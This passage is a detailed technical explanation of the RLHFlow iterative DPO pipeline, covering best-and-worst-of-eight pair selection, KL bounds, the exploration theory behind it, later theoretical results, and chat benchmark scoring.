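| 6. Scrubbing with bleach | −1.1 |
| 7. Advice to buy a descaling product | 0.3 |
| 8. Vinegar, with no rinsing step | 1.2 |

Response 4 becomes the preferred response and response 6 the rejected one. The other six are used only for this comparison. Over a whole round, at most 40,000 of the 160,000 responses end up in a pair.

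This rule is useful because it selects a pair that the reward model has probably ranked correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 3.7 between responses 4 and 6 gives response 4 a 98% chance of being preferred. The average gap across the 28 possible pairs of the eight responses is 1.5, which gives the higher-scored response an 81% chance. For responses 5 and 8, the chance is only 57%. Pairs drawn at random would therefore be mislabeled much more often. These percentages assume that the reward model's scores are accurate, and the top score of the eight is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, because overestimating a response's score can move it to the top. Other researchers have tested different pairing rules, and their findings bear on how much of the final result this choice explains.

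DPO does not use the size of the gap, so the kettle pair, with a gap of 3.7, has the same weight in the loss as a pair with a gap of 0.2.

Dong and colleagues dropped a pair when the best and worst responses were the same text. This can happen when a prompt has one short answer and the policy gives it every time. They read identical responses as a sign that little uncertainty remains about the prompt. Dropping the pair also loses no training signal, because when $a^w = a^l$ the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel for any policy and the gradient is zero.

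### Why the reward model does the ranking

The project also had a preference model, which was more accurate than the reward model on reasoning. Dong and colleagues gave three reasons for using the reward model instead.

The first consideration was the amount of compute needed to rank the responses. The reward model scores one response per run, so ranking $n$ responses takes $n$ runs. The preference model compares two responses at a time, and $n$ responses form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A round with 20,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt would therefore take 160,000 runs of the reward model or 560,000 runs of the preference model. The latter figure rises to 1.12 million if each pair is compared in both orders to cancel position bias.

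This overstates the difference somewhat, because the loop needs only the best and worst responses, not a full ranking. A knockout tournament finds them with ten comparisons: four between the eight responses, three among the winners to find the best, and three among the losers to find the worst. Running each comparison in both orders takes 400,000 runs per round, two and a half times as many as the reward model needs, and each run has to process two responses. If the preference model's choices form a cycle, the winner also depends on how the responses are paired.

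Their second reason was that the policy's responses had grown noticeably longer in early experiments. The reward model gives each response a single score, which makes it easy to subtract a length penalty before ranking, as they later did for the concise model. Their third reason was that the two models had similar accuracy except on reasoning, so they thought the reward model might be good enough. However, some of the prompts come from UltraInteract, which consists of reasoning problems, and the reward model is most likely to pick the wrong response on these. Dong and colleagues left a full comparison of the two models as judges to future work.

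### How far best-of-n moves from the policy

Taking the best of eight responses is equivalent to sampling from a different, better policy. Dong and colleagues cite a simple upper bound on the divergence between that policy and the original because their theory calls for sampling policies that differ from the current one, but only moderately.

To derive it, imagine ranking every possible response to a prompt by reward. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's probability that lies on responses with lower rewards, so $u = 0.9$ means that the response beats 90% of what the policy would write. For a single random response, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of $n$ responses falls below a given $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives its density, $n u^{n-1}$. The density of a single response is 1 everywhere, so the ratio between the two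 is also $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 8$ this is $2.08 - 0.88 = 1.20$, and for $n = 16$ it is $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$. Doubling the number of responses from 8 to 16 doubles the compute needed for generation but adds only 0.63 to the divergence.

The derivation treats every response as unique. If the policy often repeats responses, the true divergence is smaller, and it is zero if the policy always writes the same response. Citing a 2024 analysis by Ahmad Beirami and colleagues, Dong and colleagues note that the formula is an upper bound and usually a very conservative one.

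These numbers are small compared with the divergence of about 25 for a full RLHF run. The density ratio $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so choosing the best of eight responses makes no response more than eight times as likely as before. A policy moves far from its starting point only because training makes the better responses more likely and the next round selects from the new distribution.

By symmetry, the worst of eight is also within 1.20 of the policy. The best and worst are much further from each other. On average the best of eight beats 89% of the policy's responses and the worst beats 11%, and the same kind of integral gives a divergence from the best to the worst of

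$$(n-1)\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big),$$

which is about 18 for $n = 8$. Both responses in a pair are ones that the current policy could easily have written, yet they differ in reward about as much as eight samples allow.

### Eight responses or sixteen?

It is unclear whether the model generates eight responses per prompt. Dong and colleagues set $n = 8$ and describe their pairs as coming from a "best-of-8 policy and worst-of-8 policy", but the final version of the paper also gives the output of each round as 20,000 × 16 responses. An earlier version gives 20,000 × 8, which agrees with $n = 8$.

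The two temperatures could explain the different numbers, since eight responses at temperature 1.0 and eight at 0.7 would make sixteen. But if the reward model then ranked all sixteen together, the pair would be the best and worst of sixteen, contrary to the paper's description. Alternatively, Dong and colleagues may have changed the number between experiments and updated only one of the two passages. The commands in the project's code repository, RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* (2024), don't resolve the discrepancy, because they generate four responses per prompt, all at temperature 1.0, on a small test set.

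Generating and scoring sixteen responses per prompt instead of eight would take twice the compute but change the preference pairs only modestly. On average, the best of sixteen beats 94% of the policy's responses, while the best of eight beats 89%.

### The DPO step

The round's pairs now go into the DPO loss. For one pair, let

$$\Delta = h_\theta(x,a^w) - h_\theta(x,a^l)$$

be the margin, meaning how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to the SFT model, than that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\eta \Delta)$ with $\eta = 0.1$.

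At the start of the first round, the policy is the SFT model, so $\Delta = 0$ for every pair and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training increases the margin on the kettle pair to 20, then $\eta\Delta = 2$, the implied probability that response 4 is better is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and the loss is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$.

If each response has 300 tokens, a margin of 20 requires only raising the average token's probability by about 3% in the preferred response and lowering it by about 3% in the rejected one.

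The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\eta\, \sigma(-\eta\Delta)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l|x)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $\sigma(-\eta\Delta)$ scales the update in that direction. It falls from 0.5 when the margin is zero to 0.119 when the margin is 20, so a pair that the policy has already learned has less than a quarter of its original influence.

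The push to widen the margin weakens but never stops, which departs from the derivation of DPO. The derivation assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the response with the higher reward sometimes loses. If response 4 won 98% of its comparisons with response 6, the loss would be lowest at a margin of $3.7/0.1 = 37$, which is also the margin under the optimal policy $\pi^*$. In the RLHFlow loop, the response with the higher score always wins, so the loss for the pair keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum. The value $\eta = 0.1$ therefore restrains the policy less than the formula for $\pi^*$ suggests, and much of the restraint has to come from the low learning rate and the short training.

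The training in each round is short. With 20,000 pairs in batches of 128, one pass takes about 156 updates, and the round's two passes take about 312. Each GPU processes two pairs at a time and adds up the gradients from eight such steps before each update, so it handles 16 pairs per update. A batch of 128 therefore implies eight GPUs, which fit in a single server that many university groups can rent.

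### From one round to the next

The trained policy then generates responses to the next 20,000 prompts. The reward model, the reference policy and the settings all stay the same. (The reason for keeping the SFT model as the reference, instead of updating it every round, comes from the theory.)

The pairs change because the policy has changed. After a successful first round, the policy writes fewer responses like the bleach one, and the worst of its eight responses may be about as good as a middling one was before. A response that would have been in the upper half in the first round can be the rejected one in the third. The rejected responses in a dataset collected in advance stay equally bad, so the policy soon has little to learn from avoiding them.

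The loss does not return to 0.693 at the start of the second round, because the margin still measures change relative to the SFT model and the policy has moved away from it. For a new pair, the loss starts at 0.474 if the policy's changes already favour the better response by a margin of 5, and at 0.974 if they favour the worse one by the same margin. Pairs with a higher loss have more influence on training, so the second round concentrates on cases where the policy and the reward model disagree.

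The DPO step trains only on pairs of the policy's own responses. The general framework allows for an initial offline dataset, but Dong and colleagues started with an empty one. The 849,000 public comparisons therefore influence the policy only through the reward model's scores.

### All the pairs, or only the new ones?

The paper is also unclear about which pairs the policy trains on after the first round. In the pseudocode, each round adds its pairs to a dataset, and DPO runs on everything collected so far. The text likewise describes two passes over the "historical data" in each round.

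Dong and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, whereas Bai and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues had restarted from the initial model in every round. Dong and colleagues report that this halved the training time without making the results worse. They add that the policy still trains on the same data, only in a different order.

Whether that saving is possible depends on which pairs each round uses. Counting one round's 20,000 pairs as one unit of data, the options are:

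| Procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the SFT model, train on all pairs so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Continue from the last policy, train on all pairs so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Continue from the last policy, train on new pairs only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each round probably trained only on its own pairs, for a total of about 940 updates instead of 1,875. Training on the new pairs alone takes exactly half the time, while continuing from the last policy saves no time if every round still trains on all the pairs. It also fits the remark about order, because a policy that restarts before the third round sees all 60,000 pairs shuffled together, while one that continues sees them in three successive groups. The pseudocode therefore probably describes the general method, not the run that produced the main model.

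The public code weakly supports this reading. The commands that RLHFlow lists generate responses, score them and start DPO, and none combines the scored responses with those from earlier rounds. But the commands illustrate single steps, not the complete loop. Training on new pairs alone was an established option at the time. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), a similar method for reasoning problems, also generates new pairs in each round and continues training from the previous model, although it adds a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

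The choice could affect the result. If each round continued from the last policy and trained on all the pairs so far, the policy would make six passes over the first round's pairs and only two over the third's, so it would train most on responses from its weakest version. Training only on new pairs avoids this, but later rounds then don't reinforce what the policy learned earlier, which was the problem with Meta's third version of Llama 2. Dong and colleagues reported no loss in performance, which suggests that three short rounds were too few to cause much forgetting, at least on the measures they checked.

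## What does the theory of exploration prove, and how much of it does the pipeline use?

The RLHFlow loop was developed from theorems about exploration, which means deliberately collecting data where the learner is unsure. Xiong and colleagues proved them for a simplified version of RLHF called a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player who doesn't know which machine pays best has to try several, losing money on the poor ones. In a contextual bandit, the player also gets some information before each choice. In RLHF, that information is the prompt $x$ and the choice is the response $a$, which is assumed to have no effect on later prompts.

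In RLHF, the learner observes only Bradley-Terry preferences between two responses, whereas in a textbook bandit it observes rewards. The RLHF objective $J(\pi)$ also includes a KL penalty, so the best policy $\pi^*$ still varies its responses instead of always making the choice with the highest expected reward, as the best policy in a textbook bandit does.

To prove anything, Xiong and colleagues had to restrict the form of the reward. They assumed that it is linear:

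$$r^*(x,a) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,a)\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta^*_i\, \phi_i(x,a).$$

Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a vector of $d$ known features of the response, with length at most 1, and $\theta^*$ is a vector of unknown weights, with length at most $B$. If the only features were accuracy and courtesy, learning the reward would mean learning two weights. They expect the analysis to extend to richer rewards with a similar low-dimensional structure.

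### How errors in the reward hurt the policy

Suppose the learner estimates the reward as $\hat r$ and computes the best policy $\hat\pi$ for that estimate. How much worse is $\hat\pi$ than $\pi^*$? The objective under the true reward equals the objective under the estimate plus the average of $r^* - \hat r$ over the policy's responses. Under the estimate, $\pi^*$ falls short of $\hat\pi$ by exactly $\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$, by the same algebra that gave the formula for $\pi^*$. Putting these together gives

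$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi),$$

averaged over prompts. The learner loses value by underrating what the best policy would write and by overrating what its own policy writes. If the estimate is 0.3 too low on the best policy's responses and 0.5 too high on its own policy's, the loss is at most 0.8.

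Both errors are hard to control with a fixed dataset. The data may contain few responses like those of $\pi^*$, and optimisation favours responses that $\hat r$ scores too highly.

The standard remedy for overrating is pessimism, which replaces each estimated reward with a lower bound. Suppose response A's estimated reward is 2.0 ± 0.1 and response B's is 2.3 ± 0.6. An ordinary learner chooses B because its estimate is higher, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds, 1.9 and 1.7, and chooses A. If the lower bounds are valid, the overrating term can't be positive, and the data only need to cover the responses of $\pi^*$. Without pessimism, the data also need to cover any responses the learned policy might produce.

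### Measuring uncertainty

Since people only compare responses, a comparison provides information about the difference between two feature vectors. Let $z = \phi(x,a^1) - \phi(x,a^2)$ be this difference. Xiong and colleagues summarise the past comparisons in a matrix and measure a new difference against it:

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} z z^\top, \qquad \|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}.$$

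The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The norm on the right is the uncertainty of the new comparison.

Suppose the two features are accuracy and courtesy, with $\lambda = 1$, and the responses differed by one unit in accuracy only in each of 99 past pairs and by one unit in courtesy only in each of three others. Then $\Sigma$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new pair that differs by one unit in accuracy has uncertainty $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and one that differs by one unit in courtesy has uncertainty $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. For a mixed difference of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the uncertainty is 0.40, most of it due to courtesy.

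One more courtesy comparison lowers the courtesy uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.447, while one more accuracy comparison lowers the accuracy uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.0995, a reduction about a hundredth as large. A learner with a limited labelling budget should therefore ask about courtesy.

With high probability, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most $\beta$ times the uncertainty, or $\beta \|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, where $\beta$ depends on the number of features and the reward range. If $\beta = 2$, this bound is 0.2 for the accuracy pair and 1.0 for the courtesy pair.

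Uncertainty can't stay high for long if the learner keeps sampling uncertain pairs. For differences of length at most 1, a standard lemma limits how often the uncertainty can exceed a threshold $c$ to

$$\frac{3d}{\log(1+c^2)}\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda \log(1+c^2)}\Big)$$

times. With two features, $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, that is at most 45 comparisons, in whatever order they arrive.

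For a fixed dataset, Xiong and colleagues use this measure to bound the loss of a pessimistic learner by $2\beta\,\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi^*)] - \nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, where $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of a policy's responses and $\nu$ is a reference vector. If $\nu$ is the average feature vector of some existing policy, the learned policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as that policy, however poor the data is. But getting close to $\pi^*$ requires data in the direction of $\pi^*$.

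### The main agent and the enhancer

In the online setting, the learner can choose what to get feedback on. The procedure runs for $T$ rounds with $m$ prompts each, and people compare two responses to every prompt. One response comes from a policy that Xiong and colleagues call the main agent and the other from a policy they call the enhancer.

The main agent $\pi_t^1$ is the best policy for the reward estimated from all the comparisons so far. It exploits that estimate and does not explore. Used alone, it could keep producing accurate responses in one tone without ever generating the comparisons that would show people prefer another.

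The enhancer $\pi_t^2$ is the policy whose responses are most uncertain relative to the main agent's, subject to a limit on how far it may move. Let $\Gamma_t(\pi_t^1,\pi')$ be $\beta$ times the uncertainty of the difference between the two policies' average features. The enhancer maximises $\Gamma_t$ over policies that satisfy

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_t^1(\cdot|x)\big) \le \Gamma_t(\pi_t^1,\pi').$$

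In other words, the information gained has to be worth the distance moved. In the example, the enhancer would vary how polite its responses are. Some may be rude, but that doesn't matter because only the main agent's quality counts in the end.

The KL limit follows from the decomposition above. The best policy $\pi^*$ is at least as good as the main agent $\pi_t^1$, so $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t^1) \ge 0$. The decomposition and the error bound show that this difference is at most $\Gamma_t(\pi_t^1,\pi^*) - \eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_t^1)$. This expression therefore can't be negative either, so $\pi^*$ satisfies the limit. With high probability, then, the enhancer's candidates include $\pi^*$, even though the learner hasn't identified it.

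The main proof bounds the main agent's loss by $\Gamma_t(\pi_t^1,\pi^*)$, which is at most $\Gamma_t(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)$ because the enhancer has the highest uncertainty of any candidate. Every round collects comparisons between the main agent and the enhancer, so the uncertainty between them has to fall, and the bound on the main agent's loss falls with it.

### The guarantees

Xiong and colleagues prove one guarantee for learners that already have good data and another for learners that have to explore.

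If the learner starts with a varied offline dataset, it doesn't need an enhancer, and the second response can come from a fixed reference policy, such as the SFT model. The offline data must be informative about the difference between $\pi^*$ and the reference policy, and there must be roughly as many offline comparisons as online ones. Llama 2 fits this description, with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million newly collected ones. New data still help because, as the main agent moves towards $\pi^*$, its comparisons with the reference policy become more informative about how $\pi^*$ differs from that policy.

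Without such a dataset, the learner uses the enhancer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem sets $m = d/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ prompts per round and enough rounds that $T \ge d\log T$, which is on the order of $d \log d$. With high probability, the main agent in at least one of the rounds then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t^1) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_t^1) \lesssim \epsilon.$$

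The total number of comparisons is about $d^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$. The theorem doesn't identify the successful round, so the learner has to find it with a validation set.

The factor $\gamma$ measures how informative a comparison is when the rewards are far apart:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}}.$$

This is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a reward difference of $B$. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. If a response's reward lead over another grows from 5 to 6, its chance of winning rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%, and detecting that change takes a great many comparisons.

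Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 lowers $\gamma$ from 0.197 to 0.0066 and raises $1/\gamma^2$ from about 26 to about 22,600, which multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 875. With ten features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 36 rounds of 26,000 comparisons for $B = 1$, while each round needs 22.6 million for $B = 5$. Dong and colleagues left $\gamma$ out of their informal restatement of the theorem, so their version doesn't show how the number of comparisons depends on $B$.

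### Why the reference policy stays fixed

The theory also explains why the RLHFlow loop keeps the SFT model as the reference policy. Snorkel AI's round-based DPO instead measured each round's KL penalty from the previous round's policy. This weakens the penalty with every round, even though it seems as strict as before.

To see this, suppose each round reaches the exact optimum for the same reward $r$. With a moving reference, every round multiplies the previous policy by $e^{r/\eta}$ and rescales it, so after $T$ rounds

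$$\pi_T(a|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{T-1}(a|x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\eta} \;\propto\; \cdots \;\propto\; \pi_0(a|x)\, e^{T r(x,a)/\eta}.$$

This is the optimal policy for a penalty of $\eta/T$ measured from the SFT model. After three rounds at $\eta = 0.1$, the effective coefficient is 0.033. A one-point lead in reward then multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, compared with 22,000 when the reference stays fixed. As the rounds continue, the penalty shrinks towards zero and the policy approaches one that only maximises the reward. Xiong and colleagues also observe that such methods in effect optimise the reward without regularisation.

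Real training stops well short of the optimum in each round, so the drift would be smaller than these figures, but in the same direction. The drift matters most when the reward is a flawed proxy.

### How closely the pipeline follows the theory

The fixed reference policy is the only element in this comparison that the pipeline takes over unchanged:

| Element | Theory with an enhancer | RLHFlow pipeline |
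|---|---|---|
| Labels | New human preferences in every round | Scores from a fixed reward model |
| Reward | Linear in $d$ known features | Neural network |
| Main agent | Exact optimum for the estimated reward | Two passes of DPO |
| Sampled pair | One response from the main agent, one from the enhancer | Best and worst of the current policy's samples |
| Reference policy | SFT model | SFT model |
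| Rounds | On the order of $d\log d$ | 3 |

The project ran far fewer rounds than the theorem requires. Its reward model ends in a linear layer over 4,096 numbers, so if the rest of the network were frozen, the reward would be linear with $d = 4{,}096$. The theorem would then require about 44,000 rounds, each with more than ten million comparisons, at $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The project used three rounds of 20,000 comparisons, so the theorem can't explain why three rounds worked. Theorems of this kind cover the worst case, though, and real rewards may depend on far fewer directions, so three rounds aren't necessarily too few.

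The larger gap between the theory and the pipeline is in the enhancer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty has no formula outside the linear case, so they could not compute the policy that maximises it. They kept the general idea of sampling from two policies that differ a lot from each other but stay close to the current one. Meta had done something similar by varying the temperature. Dong and colleagues say that taking the best and worst of eight responses "enjoys the same theoretical guarantee" as the theorem.

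The claim would hold for two policies chosen together to maximise uncertainty within the KL limit. The main agent and $\pi^*$ would be one of the candidate pairs, so the proof would still work. But the loop maximises the difference in reward, which can select very different pairs. Suppose the estimated weights in the two-feature example are 3 for accuracy and 0.5 for courtesy. The best and worst of eight responses will then differ mainly in accuracy, where the uncertainty is 0.1. Pairs that differ mainly in courtesy have five times the uncertainty, but the loop will rarely choose them because their reward gap is small.

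The KL limit is easier to satisfy. The worst-of-eight policy's KL divergence from the current policy is at most 1.20, so at $\eta = 0.1$ the left-hand side of the limit is at most 0.12. Nobody can compute the information gain for a neural network, so whether it reaches 0.12 is unknown.

The alternative guarantee, which needs no enhancer, doesn't apply to the pipeline either. It requires the policy's training comparisons to include a varied offline dataset, and the project started with no offline data.

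Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise this pattern in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, observing that papers with provable exploration strategies often run their experiments on heuristic variants, which leaves a significant gap between theory and practice. They classify the RLHFlow loop as passive exploration, which relies on the randomness of the policy's own sampling.

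### Labels from a fixed reward model

Even a perfect enhancer would not make the theorem apply to human preferences, because no person labels responses during the loop. Xiong and colleagues define online learning as learning that can query people during training. They classify methods that label new responses with a fixed learned reward as offline learning with pseudo-labels. This category includes PPO with a fixed reward model and, by their definition, the RLHFlow loop.

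A guarantee for such a loop would concern the proxy reward. Even if the loop found the best policy $\hat\pi$ for the reward model's scores $\hat r$, that policy's loss under human preferences would still be the one in the decomposition above. More rounds can't reduce this loss, because $\hat r$ never changes. The theory offers pessimism for this situation, and practical versions exist, though the RLHFlow loop doesn't use either of the following. Thomas Coste and colleagues train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance between their scores, so a response the models disagree on gets a lower reward. Xiong and colleagues derived a pessimistic form of DPO that adds a margin to each pair based on the difference in uncertainty between its two responses.

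With a fixed reward model, there is also nothing to explore in the bandit sense, because the learner can get the score of any response. It only has to find a policy that scores well. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites the workflow as a method for approximating the optimal policy once the reward is known, a step that the exploration theorems assume can be done.

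Working in rounds can still help with that task, for a reason Xiong and colleagues give when discussing rejection sampling. Rejection sampling draws responses from the SFT model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its reward, so that the accepted responses follow the optimal policy. If a typical response scores one point below the best and $\eta = 0.1$, the acceptance rate is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues propose moving through intermediate policies with a gradually weaker penalty. With eleven steps, each step accepts about 40% of responses.

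This argument fits the RLHFlow loop better than the exploration theorems do, because it assumes a fixed reward and needs no uncertainty estimate. It still applies only by analogy, since the loop trains with DPO on the best and worst responses and keeps the same $\eta$ throughout. Xiong and colleagues regard pseudo-labels as a second choice after online human feedback.

### Faster learning under the KL penalty

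Later theorists improved the guarantees and brought them somewhat closer to the pipeline. In the original theorem, the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, as is typical of ordinary bandits, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Zhao and colleagues proved that the KL penalty allows $1/\epsilon$, so the same reduction takes ten times as many.

The reason is that the objective is flat near its maximum. The loss of a policy $\hat\pi$ equals $\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$. If the estimated reward differs from the true one by a small error $\Delta(x,a)$, this is approximately

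$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)}{2\eta},$$

averaged over prompts, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Errors in the estimated reward shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons, and the loss therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their lower bound grows with the smaller of $1/(\eta\epsilon)$ and $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\eta$ is still the KL coefficient (their paper uses $\eta$ for its inverse). The faster rate therefore applies only when the target loss $\epsilon$ is smaller than about $\eta$.

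The algorithm has two stages. The learner first samples pairs of responses from the SFT model, fits a reward and computes an intermediate policy. It then samples from the intermediate policy and refits the reward to all the data. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to $D^2/\eta^2$ in the first stage and to $1/(\eta\epsilon)$ in the second. The coefficient $D$ describes how well the SFT model's responses reveal errors in the reward on any other response. Because $D$ concerns reward errors, it can be moderate even if the SFT model would very rarely produce the final policy's responses.

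A two-stage algorithm without an enhancer is much closer to RLHFlow's three rounds than an algorithm with thousands of rounds. But it uses new preference labels in both stages and relies on good coverage from the SFT model, which is hard to check. Both stages also have a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is now the largest possible reward, so the penalty for a wide reward range remains.

### Large reward gaps

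Chen and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on the reward range, which they trace to the choice of the second response. If that response comes from a weak policy, the first one wins almost every time, whether it is good or excellent, so the comparison provides little information. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore works in stages. In each stage, one response comes from the policy being trained and the other from a fixed sampler. The trained policy then becomes the sampler for the next stage. Each stage improves on its sampler by at least a constant amount of reward, so a number of stages proportional to the reward range is enough to get close to the best policy.

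The resulting number of comparisons is about $d R_{\max}^7/\epsilon^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the width of the reward range. The theorem measures the reward gap without a KL penalty and assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. Ignoring constants, $R_{\max}^7$ falls below $e^{2R_{\max}}$, roughly the growth rate of $1/\gamma^2$, only when the range reaches about 7. With a reward gap that large, the better response wins 99.9% of the time. The result matters most for questions with one clearly correct answer, where such lopsided preferences are common.

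Chen and colleagues also tested their explanation with the RLHFlow code, using iterative DPO on a Llama-3-8B SFT model. In one version, both responses came from the current policy, and in the other, one came from the current policy and one from the SFT model. After three rounds, the first version's policy beat the SFT model in 91.2% of comparisons and the second's in 89.4%. Their average rewards differed more, at about −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table for this test swaps these rewards, but its main results and discussion agree with the order given here.) The experiment supports RLHFlow's choice to draw both responses from the current policy, though a reward model judged the results.

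### Is the enhancer necessary?

The strongest theoretical support for leaving out the enhancer comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their learner fits a reward to the data and uses the best policy for it, with no bonus for uncertainty. One response comes from this policy and the other from the SFT model. They prove that regret, the total loss over $T$ rounds, grows only as $\log T$, so doubling the number of rounds adds a constant amount to the bound. The result also holds for general preferences that don't follow Bradley-Terry.

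This works because the KL penalty keeps every possible optimal policy close to the SFT model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response's probability can change only by a factor between $e^{-1/\eta}$ and $e^{1/\eta}$. Given enough samples, the SFT model will therefore produce anything the best policy might write. However, the regret bound includes a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$, which is 2.7 at a KL coefficient of 1 and 22,000 at RLHFlow's 0.1.

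Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six possible responses and a coefficient of 1. Greedy sampling learned about as fast as methods with an uncertainty bonus but had slightly higher regret. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about a coefficient of 0.1, where the theoretical penalty for skipping exploration is thousands of times larger.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved a stronger result for a less demanding measure of regret. Kang measures only whether the learned reward ranks the right response first, and ignores the probabilities of all the others. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of rounds. The proof also covers online DPO. Both responses come from the current policy and the SFT model remains the reference, so the setting is closer to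 the RLHFlow loop than that of any earlier theorem.

However, Kang assumes that for every prompt the best response beats every other response by at least a fixed margin. This is plausible for a short list of distinct answers but doubtful for free text, where changing a comma produces a different response of almost the same quality. Kang's learner also refits its reward to new preference labels after every comparison, which the RLHFlow loop never does.

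## How well did the resulting models score?

Dong and colleagues tested the SFT model, the main model, and a baseline they trained with ordinary offline DPO on a public preference dataset. They used three chat benchmarks, in which a GPT-4 model judges open-ended answers, and six academic benchmarks, most of which have known correct answers. The scores date from spring 2024, and the comparisons below are with models from that time unless otherwise dated.

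### The three chat benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn prompts. The tested model and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo both answer every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then judges each pair of answers by estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself.

The judge likes long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

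$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{length}}/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is GPT-4 Turbo. The first term is the general difference in quality between them. In the second term, $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is its standard deviation. The third term adjusts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. If the first and third terms sum to −1.0 for a prompt and a longer answer adds 0.6, the predicted chance of winning is 40%, compared with 27% without the length term.

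With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, depending on how much detail the instructions asked for. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the correlation is weaker evidence that AlpacaEval 2 can order two similar models correctly.

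MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight areas. Each question has a fixed follow-up, so each model gives 160 answers. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer, and the score is the average.

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena. A judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers with those of a March 2023 version of GPT-4, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Arena-Hard did not correct its scores for answer length when Dong and colleagues used it.

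### Chat results

The main model's Hugging Face page lists these scores:

| Model | Size | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8B | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO baseline | 8B | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
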